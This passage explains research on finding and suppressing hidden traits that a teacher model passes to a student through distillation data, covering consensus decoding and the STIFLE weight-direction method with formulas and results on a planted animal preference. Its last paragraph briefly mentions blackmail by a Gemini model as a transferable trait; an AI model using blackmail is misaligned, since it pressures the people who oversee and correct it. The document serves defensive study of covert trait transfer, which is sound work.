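Developers can also find or suppress an unknown trait by comparing several datasets. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes consensus decoding, which Narang and collaborators proposed in July 2026. The method is for cases where a developer has several datasets for the same task and only a minority of them carry a hidden trait. Requiring agreement when the model generates text can keep that trait out of the output. It doesn't stop a student from learning the trait from any one dataset. It also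 wouldn't help if the same teacher had written all the datasets, because they would all share the trait.

Egan and colleagues' own method, STIFLE, relies on one teacher having written all the data. It assumes that the teacher's trait affects a student in much the same way whatever the task, while the skills that the student learns vary from task to task. The researchers fine-tune the same base model separately on $m$ datasets and record each change in its weights, $\Delta_j$. They then compute the average change $\bar\Delta$ and a matrix $S$ of how the changes vary:

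$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top, \qquad \hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

The vector $\hat u$ is the estimated direction of the trait. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions that change consistently. Suppose training moves the model's weights by 5 units on average along a skill direction, with a variance of 4, and by 1 unit along the trait direction, with a variance of 0.01. If the two changes vary independently, the estimate's component along each direction is the mean change divided by its variance, which is 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait. The estimate therefore points almost entirely towards the trait, even though training moves the weights further along the skill direction.

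The developer can then subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the trait's part of a weight change $\Delta$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle \Delta, \hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number lists, news summaries and mathematical reasoning, using a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for a particular animal. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to the tenth. Some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference while roughly preserving performance on the task. Much larger values made the model mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer could use these larger values to discover the trait before deciding whether to remove it.

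STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. The researchers tested only animal preferences in one model, and used the same system prompt to produce the preference in every task. They argue that missing a trait that transfers inconsistently would be fairly harmless, because a student would not acquire it reliably. Gemini's blackmail may be a counterexample. Its transfer depended heavily on who had answered the role-play prompts, so it might vary a lot between datasets and still matter when it appears.
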